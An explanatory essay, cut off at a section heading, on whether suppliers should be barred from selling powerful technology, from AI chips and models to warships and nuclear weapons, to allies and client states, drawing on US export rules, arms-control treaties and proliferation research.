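# Export restrictions on powerful technology: should a developer be barred from selling capabilities to allies and client states?

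## What is an export restriction, and whom does it bind?

An export restriction limits what a state or company may transfer to people in other countries. A transfer can be a sale, a gift, a licence to manufacture, shared know-how, a copied file or rented time on a machine. Governments have long restricted transfers of weapons. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence.

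Most export restrictions are aimed at rivals. The American chip controls are typical. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs most American export controls, states in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that their purpose is to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. Refusing to sell to friendly states is much rarer, and it raises the separate question of whether anyone should bar a supplier from selling a powerful capability to states that it has promised to defend or that depend on it. Governments have faced this question over warships, nuclear weapons, missile defences, fighter aircraft and drones. In June 2026 it arose for AI, when the US government directed the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two of its models, including users in allied countries.

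### Who imposes the restriction

Most restrictions are export controls, national rules by which the supplier's own government forbids certain transfers abroad or requires a licence for them. An American firm, for example, needs a licence to ship a top-end AI chip to China. The control binds the firm, which is responsible for any breach. The Chinese buyer is not a party to it, and the US government can loosen or tighten it unilaterally.

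A treaty with a rival takes that freedom away. Some arms treaties contain a non-transfer clause, in which the parties promise not to pass the weapons the treaty limits, or the know-how behind them, to other states. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences and promised not to transfer such systems to other states. While the treaty stood, an American president could not have sold one to a friendly government without breaking a promise to Moscow. Such clauses are meant to protect a balance of power, in which no state or bloc can impose its will on the others.

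A company can also restrict its own sales voluntarily. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only a limited release, but sold Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the general public. Such a policy binds only the company, which can change its mind, and competitors can still sell something similar.

### Rivals, allies and client states

An ally is a state with a defence treaty or a standing security partnership with the supplier. A client state is a weaker state that depends on the supplier for its security or technology. The two categories overlap, and American regulations use neither term. BIS instead sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5, for example, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

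Under the chip controls, licensing terms differ for rivals, allies and client states. For China, a rival, the 2023 rule required a licence that BIS would normally refuse. Japan, a treaty ally, belongs to none of the groups for which that rule required a licence. The United Arab Emirates is a client in that it relies on the United States for advanced chips. Most shipments there need a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), but BIS starts from a presumption that it will grant one.

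Whether a sale needs a licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where it is. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Tokyo is treated differently from Japanese companies there.

### How an American export licence works

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons and military services, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department handle reactor parts and the technology for making nuclear material. BIS handles most other exports, including AI chips and other "dual-use" goods, which are commercial products with military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations, and the part titled *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines what they cover.

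A seller first checks whether the regulations cover the item. They cover everything located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. But a covered item needs a licence only if another provision requires one.

To find out whether a sale needs a licence, the seller looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and one or more reasons for control. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and BIS controls them chiefly for "regional stability". The seller then checks whether that reason applies to the destination country, who will receive the goods, and how they will be used. A standing exception may cover a sale that would otherwise need a licence. In 2023, BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing, which covers, among other things, powerful chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres.

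If no exception fits, the seller applies for a license. An application for AI chips must include a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the shipment's combined computing power, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Officials then decide under a published review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review.

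The policy for reviewing license applications matters a great deal in practice. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still had to apply for a license, but they no longer had to expect a refusal.

### Re-export, end use and products made abroad

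Limiting sales to trusted buyers would be pointless as a safeguard if those buyers could freely resell. When a licensed buyer passes a controlled item to a forbidden one, officials call it diversion. The regulations therefore also cover re-export, which is shipment from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", which is a change of user or use within the same foreign country. A distributor in a friendly state may need American permission to sell to another firm in that state. BIS may check on buyers abroad before it grants a licence and after delivery, though it undertakes to comply with the host country's laws as far as possible.

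Some controls depend on end use, meaning what the recipient will do with the item. For example, a foreign-made component can come under the regulations because the seller knows it will go into a supercomputer in China. End-use controls can also apply long after a sale. Under BIS's November 2026 chip rule, a foreign data centre may need authorisation for chips it already owns if it starts using them to serve restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

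An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France, which lawyers call a deemed export. The relevant country is the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and according to BIS's *Deemed exports* the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. This matters in practice for AI developers, whose research staff come from many countries. The June 2026 directive extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

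American export regulations also cover some goods that never enter the United States. For example, they apply to a foreign product when controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for goods bound for a handful of embargoed countries. For some sensitive items the permitted share is zero.

The other route, the foreign direct product rule, requires no American parts. It dates from May 1959, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items*. A product made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct result of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the direct result of such technology or software. BIS now applies a version of the rule to advanced chips, whatever their destination.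 Suppose a firm outside the United States designs an AI chip and has it made in Taiwan on American-designed machinery. If the chip is powerful enough, BIS claims authority over its sale to any third country.

This claim rests on American law, which does not replace other countries' laws. A foreign company may have to follow both Washington's rules and its own government's, and permission from one does not excuse it from the other's rules. An ally's firms may therefore be bound by a restriction that their own parliament never passed.

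### Chips, weights and hosted access

AI capability can cross a border in three main forms, and each leaves the supplier with a different amount of control afterwards.

Chips are the most like ordinary goods, because they are made in factories and shipped, and customs officers can in principle count them. A buyer with enough of them can train its own models as well as run other people's. A customer can also rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, which the industry calls remote access. BIS used to advise that the export regulations did not cover this service, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For several years, it appeared that a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could rent them in a neighbouring country. The November 2026 rule set out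 to close that route for large customers.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer cannot recall a copy. In January 2025 BIS added an entry to the control list for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. The government never enforced the entry, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

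Anyone may download an open-weight model. Software that its owner has made available to the public without restriction, for instance on a public website, generally counts as "published", and the regulations do not cover it, though certain encryption software is an exception. A developer that posts its weights makes them available in every country at once, including rival countries, and has normally needed no licence to do so.

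With hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights, and the customer sends requests over the internet and gets back answers, code or other results. The developer can watch how people use the model, refuse some requests, and end the service. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, Americans included, rather than sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known American use of export-control powers on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

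Recipient states have the opposite order of preference, because they keep chips they have bought if relations sour but can lose hosted access in an afternoon.

### How the rules measure a chip

To control "advanced" chips, officials need a number that separates them from ordinary ones. Theirs is total processing performance, or TPP, which the technical notes to the 2023 rule define as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

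The basic operation is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. AI models consist mostly of these operations. MacTOPS is the number of them, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips handle short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length keeps a maker from looking better or worse by quoting speed in a different format. If the formats still give different results, BIS uses the highest. It also adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

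One example is the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. NVIDIA (2022) gave its speed as 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so MacTOPS is 1,000, and the TPP is 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000. The chip runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is again 16,000.

BIS counts only a chip's speed without sparsity, a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros. NVIDIA's current specification lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, but that speed depends on sparsity, and using it would double the TPP. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, close enough to 16,000 for most purposes.

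The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Its predecessor, the A100, has a TPP of 4,992, only 4 per cent above the threshold. Chips below the threshold are also covered if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, excluding any part made with older, flat transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 20.

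TPP can also be added up across many chips, and the November 2026 rule does this for rented computing. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another restricted country. At 16,000 TPP each, 750 H100s would provide 12 million TPP. TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia's H100 server holds eight chips, so 750 would fill about 94 servers. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw roughly half a megawatt before cooling. A data centre with faster chips would reach the limit with fewer of them.

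## Why would anyone stop a state from arming its own friends?

Supplying a friend with weapons usually benefits the supplier. A well-armed ally deters common enemies, needs less help in a war, and tends to listen to the country that sells it spare parts. Smith and Udis (2001) point out in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control* that a state saves money when it gives up building a weapon under an arms treaty but loses income when it gives up an export. A government that stops its own exporters from arming friends therefore needs a reason that outweighs these losses. There are six main reasons, some of which protect a balance of power, while others protect the supplier's own lead.

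### The friend may turn, or fall

Weapons can outlast the friendship that justified the sale. The United States sold F-14 fighters, then among its best aircraft, to Iran under the Shah. After the 1979 revolution, the planes belonged to a government hostile to the United States.

A friendly government can also change sides while staying in power. Between 1958 and 1960, the Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for uranium-enrichment and plutonium plants and trained Chinese technicians, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009). Moscow did so partly because it feared an American attack on China and wanted to help China deter one. The two governments soon fell out. China tested a bomb in 1964, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border.

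Other friends stay on the same side but become harder to lead once armed. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that until well into the 1960s, Washington and Moscow each saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Dealing with nuclear-armed allies, they argue, gave both superpowers an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

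In Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholars' reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that France and China mattered so much and argues that Moscow's main worry was always West Germany. He thinks Washington stopped sharing nuclear weapons with allies because the Soviet Union had become able to strike American territory, which made a war in Europe far more dangerous and central control of the weapons more urgent. If he is right, Washington was more worried about war than about disloyal allies.

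### The friend may leak

A friend may pass on what it receives, deliberately or through carelessness. Kroenig describes much of the history of nuclear proliferation as a chain of such transfers. The Soviet Union helped China, which gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design from 1981 to 1986. From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan, with the help of the scientist A. Q. Khan, supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The Soviet Union had no control over what China and Pakistan passed on.

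During the Cold War, Western governments tried to keep weapons and dual-use goods out of communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced the lists through its own law. Neutral states broadly complied, often after American pressure, according to Smith and Udis. The United States and its allies repeatedly argued over whether CoCom should only deny the Soviet Union military goods or also wage a wider economic war.

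The best-known breach involved companies from two American allies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules barred the sale, so the exporters described the machines in their paperwork as simpler models. CoCom learned of it only in late 1985, when an employee of the Japanese trading firm involved reported it. American officials said the machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter propellers, making Soviet submarines harder for the US Navy to track. In 1988 Congress imposed three-year bans on imports or government contracts from the companies involved.

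The extent of the damage from the sale is disputed, because quieter Soviet submarines had begun to appear before the machines arrived. The case is also weaker evidence for refusing allies than it may seem, because Japan and Norway had made the equipment themselves. An American refusal to sell them advanced weapons would not have stopped the leak, and preventing it would have required better enforcement in Tokyo and Oslo.

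### A transfer can undo a bargain with the rival

Rivals sometimes agree to limit a weapon, but the limit can become worthless if one of them gives the weapon to an ally. Suppose two rivals agree to hold 100 missiles each. If one gives 50 to an ally on the other's border and builds 50 replacements, it still holds 100, but its rival now faces 150. Negotiators try to prevent this with non-transfer clauses. Each government then refuses to arm its own friends so that its rival will keep doing the same.

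Coe and Vaynman apply similar reasoning to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Scholars had usually described the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for civilian nuclear help and a promise of eventual disarmament, or as a cartel, through which the superpowers imposed their will. In Coe and Vaynman's game-theoretic model, which combines the two accounts, most states will forgo nuclear weapons if they expect their neighbours to do the same. The superpowers can manage to coerce the few holdouts only if most states comply willingly, and they have to do it together, so that they share the burden and neither exploits the other's restraint.

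The two scholars tested the model on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They found support for the model and, contrary to earlier studies, concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation.

The collusion had gaps, however. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. The United States made a similar exception for Pakistan. It had tried to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Pakistan was too useful to alienate, and President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington would "set that aside for the time being". The superpowers were most restrained where a transfer would have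 most alarmed the other. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding the cooperation on which non-proliferation rested.

### The client may start a war

A client with new weapons may use them, and its supplier may then have to choose between joining the war and watching a friend lose. Scholars call the supplier's fear of being dragged into an unwanted war entrapment, and the client's fear that help will not come abandonment. *To Arm or to Ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) studies how a patron, a great power that protects a weaker state, manages both fears.

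On their account the patron makes two judgements. It asks how closely the client's security interests match its own, and then whether the client could already deter and defeat its main enemy. The combinations give four predictions:

| | Client weaker than its enemy | Client stronger than its enemy |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests match closely** | Defence pact and substantial arms | Defence pact, no substantial arms |
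| **Interests match in part** | Substantial arms, no unconditional pact | Neither |

They count arms transfers as substantial if they have at least two of three features: large size, offensive weapons and a standing arrangement for future supply. The right-hand column covers friends whom the patron refuses to arm heavily because they can already defend themselves, and extra weapons would mostly tempt them to press their claims by force. In the lower left-hand cell, the patron arms a weak client to protect it but avoids a treaty that would oblige the patron to fight. Taiwan's history fits the left-hand column. The United States gave Taiwan both a pact and arms from 1954, then ended the pact when it normalised relations with China in 1979 but kept supplying weapons.

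The theory helps to explain an odd pattern in American military aid in 2015. The United States gave its 32 treaty allies a combined 2 per cent of its foreign military financing, while five countries without a treaty received over 90 per cent, including 55 per cent for Israel and 23 per cent for Egypt. These figures exclude the American weapons that rich allies such as Japan pay for themselves.

Yarhi-Milo and colleagues think entrapment, or being drawn into a friend's war, is mainly a danger of alliances. A government that has signed a defence pact damages its reputation if it stays out of its ally's war, but one that has only sold weapons has not promised to fight. A patron can therefore sometimes avoid entrapment by supplying arms instead of signing a pact, so fear of war is a poor reason to refuse friends all weapons. It is a better reason to refuse them offensive weapons, which an enemy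 may read as approval of an attack. The patron can also set conditions on use, but clients may break them in a crisis, and violations can be hard to verify.

The theory has had a limited test, because neither of the cases the three scholars examined in detail, Taiwan and Israel, had another credible patron. A client with a choice of suppliers would be harder to restrain. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, identified two opposing effects. Weapons may make a client more aggressive, but reliance on a single supplier may restrain it, because that supplier can stop deliveries in a crisis. A supplier that refuses to sell avoids emboldening the client but also gives up this leverage.

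### The sale may upset a region

A weapon that makes one country safer can make its neighbour less safe, and the neighbour then buys weapons too. Levine and Smith (1997), in *The arms trade and the stability of regional arms races*, model two potentially hostile countries that divide their income between consumption and imported arms. Each country's security depends on its stock of weapons relative to the other's, so one country's purchase lowers the other's welfare, and both can end up poorer without being safer. Outside suppliers can slow the race by refusing to sell to both countries.

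Governments have acted on this reasoning. According to Smith and Udis, the United States refused until late 1997 to sell F-16 fighters to any Latin American country except Venezuela. In 1991 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who were also leading arms exporters, declared that states should restrict excessive or destabilising transfers. Such transfers are hard to identify in advance. The strategist Colin Gray rejects the idea of a destabilising weapon because he holds that governments, not weapons, cause wars.

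Some evidence suggests that arms imports lead to war. Craft and Smaldone (2002), in *The Arms Trade and the Incidence of Political Violence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that arms transfers between 1967 and 1997 predicted a higher probability of war there. But governments that expect a war also buy more weapons, so the correlation alone cannot show whether the weapons made war more likely.

Refusing to sell arms can also backfire. An embargo raises the effective price of imports, which makes domestic production more attractive (Levine, Mouzakis and Smith, 2000, *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*). Building an arms industry is also an irreversible investment (Smith and Levine, 2000, *Arms export controls and proliferation*). Controls can calm a regional arms race, but a buyer that responds by building factories will still have them long after the supplier lifts the controls.

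### The supplier may want its clients dependent

A client that can make its own advanced weapons has less need of its supplier. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues note that sales of advanced arms can transfer technology to the client, making it less dependent and reducing the patron's leverage. Governments rarely give this as their reason for refusing a sale.

*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) offers a general theory of who shares nuclear technology. When a state gets the bomb, states strong enough to invade it can no longer do so safely, and their threats carry less weight. A regional nuclear crisis may draw them in, and they have to devote money and attention to monitoring the new arsenal. Their promises of protection also lose value, because a state with its own bomb depends less on them. Weak states have none of these problems, since they could never have invaded, and they may gain if the new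 arsenal constrains a stronger rival.

Kroenig therefore predicts that states will seldom give nuclear help to countries over which they can project military power, will be more willing to help countries with which they share an enemy, and will be less willing to help when they depend on a superpower that objects. Kroenig's 2009 article, also called *Exporting the Bomb*, tested these predictions statistically and found no support for the rival idea that states sell nuclear technology for money. According to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), the data covered 1951 to 2000, and members of the NPT were less likely to supply help.

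In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig lists twelve countries that received what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could make it. France supplied five of the twelve, China and Pakistan three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany one each. These add up to more than twelve because Pakistan and Iran each had two suppliers. The United States is not listed as a supplier.

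That absence fits the theory, though it results partly from the definition, which excludes missiles and bombers. The submarine missiles that the United States sold to Britain therefore do not count. Italy's help to Iraq and West Germany's to Brazil fit the theory less well, because both suppliers relied on American protection.

Kroenig estimated that countries receiving sensitive nuclear assistance faced about eight times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year as otherwise similar countries, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances (the coefficient was 2.093, and e^2.093 is about 8.1). Among the 18 countries with an active weapons programme, the ratio was about 4.4. These estimates rest on few cases, since only nine countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. The effect remained when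 Kroenig dropped each of those three in turn.

Refusing to help a state can keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help in the 1960s, both refused, and it never built a bomb. But in Kroenig's results, industrial capacity mattered even more than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons as a country without that capacity. Refusal is therefore likely to hold back a poor client much longer than a rich ally with its own factories and engineers.

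Protecting allies may also reduce their demand for nuclear weapons. In the same model, countries that had a defence pact with a nuclear power faced about a sixth of the risk of those without one, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Even civilian nuclear help carries some risk. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (Fuhrmann, 2008) found that it made states more willing to start weapons programmes and more likely to acquire a bomb.

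### Balance or lead?

One way to tell whether a refusal protects a balance of power or the supplier's own lead is to ask whether the rival would welcome it. Moscow wanted Washington to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany, but it did not want CoCom's export controls, which were meant to hold back Soviet forces. By this test, a supplier protects a balance when it keeps a bargain with its rival or refuses to tip a regional contest. It protects its own lead when it guards against leaks or keeps clients dependent. Refusing because a friend may turn hostile can protect either one, depending on whom the friend would threaten. A supplier that fears being dragged into war is mainly trying to keep the peace, and its rival will often share that fear.

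Refusing to arm an ally can both reassure a rival and keep the ally dependent. Keeping the bomb from West Germany, for example, reassured Moscow and kept Bonn reliant on American protection. A 1992 US planning document, quoted in *American Affairs*, was open about the second purpose, warning that unchecked proliferation could tempt Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons and start them toward global competition. Smith and Udis observe that buyers, who take no part in the agreements that bind them, see export controls as hypocritical, selective and discriminatory.

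### The suppliers' game

Refusing a sale achieves little if another supplier takes the order. Smith and Udis describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, much like the one a cartel faces. Suppliers share an interest in restraint, but each gains by cheating if it can avoid detection. In *The arms trade and arms control*, Levine and Smith (1995) study a fuller version, in which a few suppliers care about both profit and the security consequences of their sales. They ask whether a cartel of these suppliers could last.

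A small example with invented numbers shows how the problem works. Two suppliers, A and B, each decide whether to sell a weapon. The table gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B refrains | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A sells** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, both sell. When B refrains, A gets 5 by selling and 3 by refraining. When B sells, A gets 1 by selling and 0 by refraining. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both had refrained.

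Repeated play can change this. Suppose each supplier refrains until the other sells, and from then on always sells. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a supplier gives to the next round compared with the present one. Permanent restraint is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A supplier that breaks the agreement gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

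3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, and therefore

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Here d is the weight a government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At d = 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so the agreement holds. At d = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the agreement collapses. A government has a low d if it expects to lose office soon or badly needs the money now.

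The speed of detection matters too. If a supplier that cheats gets two rounds at 5 before the other supplier finds out, the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least 0.71. The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale went undetected for about three years.

Now add an outside supplier that has joined no agreement and meets a share s of the demand that A and B refuse. Mutual restraint had been worth 2 more than a free-for-all, and the outsider removes a share s of that benefit, which leaves restraint worth 3 − 2s. The threshold becomes

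d ≥ [5 − (3 − 2s)]/(5 − 1) = (1 + s)/2.

If the outsider meets half the demand, restraint is worth 2 and the suppliers' patience, d, must be at least 0.75. If it meets nine-tenths, restraint is worth only 1.2 and d must be at least 0.95. As the outsider's share, s, nears 1, no realistic supplier is patient enough, and restraint becomes worth no more than open competition.

This version keeps a lone seller's gain at 5, although the outsider would compete for those sales too. If that gain also falls, to 5 − 2s, the threshold becomes 1/(2 − s). At s = 0.5 the threshold is then 0.67 instead of 0.75, but it still rises to 1 when the outsider can meet all the demand.

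Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel to regulate transfers of nuclear technology, more suppliers enter the market and compete. The United States and the Soviet Union long blocked such competition, but Gheorghe thinks the conditions that let them do so may be eroding. The United States later faced a similar problem with drones, where China was the outside supplier.

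The game has no buyers, so it cannot show how a client might build its own factories after a refusal. Its payoffs arrive at once, whereas a friend may turn hostile decades after a sale. It also assumes there is always another round. That is reasonable for fighter aircraft, which need spare parts for years, but a buyer needs a bomb design only once, and after that sale there may be no future trade with which to punish the seller.

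Real suppliers can do more than sell or refrain. They can walk out of talks, as China did from the discussions among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council after President George H. W. Bush decided to sell F-16s to Taiwan. They can also pressure an outside supplier or pay it to stay out of the market, which lowers s. The United States once bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova to keep them from Iran.

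## How have rivals agreed not to pass weapons to their allies?

Since 1922, several rival governments have promised each other by treaty not to pass weapons to their allies. The promise usually accompanies a cap on the parties' own forces, because a cap alone is easy to get round.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed to a cap of 100 missiles each, and A builds 30 more for its ally C, which is within range of B. The table compares the result with the original bargain and with three ways of restoring equality:

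| | Missiles facing A | Missiles facing B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody transfers any | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A gives C 30 | 100 | 130 | 230 |
| B gives 30 to an ally of its own | 130 | 130 | 260 |
| A and B raise B's cap to 130 | 130 | 130 | 260 |
| C's missiles count against A's cap | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Two of the remedies keep the rivals equal but leave them with 60 more missiles between them than they had agreed. Counting C's missiles against A's cap keeps the total at 200, but A would then have only 70 of its own and would be responsible for 30 that another government commands. Banning the transfer avoids these problems.

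A ban on passing weapons to allies also has to cover know-how, since a country could send its ally the drawings and let the ally build the missiles. Such a ban cannot stop an ally from arming itself without help. Soviet negotiators faced this problem in 1974, when they objected to equal ceilings with the United States partly because Britain, France and China also had nuclear forces aimed at the Soviet Union (Huisken, 1980, *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*). They gave up their demand for compensation for those forces later that year.

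### Warships: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties could not build or acquire a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, though Britain kept the *Hood*, which was already larger. No capital ship could carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches.

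Four articles of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with ships for other navies. The broadest, Article XVIII, forbade the parties to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship so that it might join the navy of "any foreign Power". It covered warships of every size and made no exception for allies. This mattered immediately because the treaty required the parties to dispose of dozens of ships. They had to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets, though they could keep a few for training. Britain, for example, could not transfer its surplus battleships to an ally and take them back in a war.

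The parties could still build new warships for foreign customers. Under Article XV, a ship built for a country outside the treaty had to meet the same limits on size and guns as the parties' own ships. Article XVI required the builder's government to tell the other parties when the customer signed the contract and when the yard laid the keel, and to give them the ship's main dimensions. But the treaty did not limit how many ships a yard could build for outsiders, so a party could have filled its yards with battleships for a friendly government and seized them when war came. Article XVII dealt with this by forbidding a party at war to use as its own warships any that were under construction for another country, or finished but not delivered.

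The parties had recently faced both problems. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. Germany then transferred two warships, the *Goeben* and the *Breslau*, to the Ottoman navy, and their attacks on Russian ports in October helped bring the Ottomans into the war. Britain also took over a battleship it was building for Chile, used it at the Battle of Jutland as HMS *Canada*, and sold it back to Chile in 1920. The treaty would have ruled out both the wartime use and the sale.

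According to the National Library of New Zealand's copy of the treaty, Article XXII allowed a party at war to suspend most of its obligations, including the ban on transfers, but not Article XVII, which would otherwise have been useless.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the ban ended when the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In September 1940 the United States gave Britain fifty old destroyers in return for leases on bases, a deal that Article XVIII would have forbidden in peacetime.

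### Nuclear weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how many countries have nuclear weapons, not how many weapons each may hold. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had tested a device before 1967. In Article I, these states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. The second promise does not cover help to another nuclear-weapon state, so the United States may help Britain to design a warhead but may not give it a finished one.

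The wording followed a long quarrel over a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, called the multilateral force. American officials proposed it to the allies in December 1960, hoping to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. In its best-known version, the force would have had 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris missiles and a crew drawn from several NATO countries. The United States would have kept a veto over firing. The US Navy ran a destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*, with sailors from several allied navies in 1964 and 1965 to show that mixed crews could work.

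Moscow saw the fleet as a way for West Germany to get partial control of nuclear weapons. An American veto only partly reassured Moscow, since Washington might later give it up. The dispute continued in the treaty talks, where the American draft of August 1965 barred transferring nuclear weapons to the national control of non-nuclear states but left room for a force owned jointly by an alliance. The Soviet draft of September 1965 also barred transfers through groups of states.

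By then President Johnson had stopped pressing for the fleet, which had divided the allies, and in late 1966 the two governments settled on wording that ruled it out. In return, Moscow tolerated NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. The United States told its allies that the treaty prohibited transfers of nuclear weapons and of control over them, but did not cover aircraft or missiles without warheads, consultation on nuclear planning, or the stationing of American warheads in allied countries under American control. Allied pilots still train to drop American bombs guarded by American troops. The United States also held that the treaty would no longer apply once the allies had decided to go to war. American diplomats showed these interpretations to Soviet officials, who did not object.

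Article I has mostly held. No government is known to have given another state a finished nuclear weapon since the treaty took effect in 1970. The more damaging transfers of materials and designs came largely from governments that had not signed. China, for example, helped Pakistan's weapons programme before joining in 1992. Russia has also used the exception for stationing. When President Putin announced in 2023 that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, he cited American practice in Europe and said that Russia would keep control of the weapons.

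### Missile defences: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

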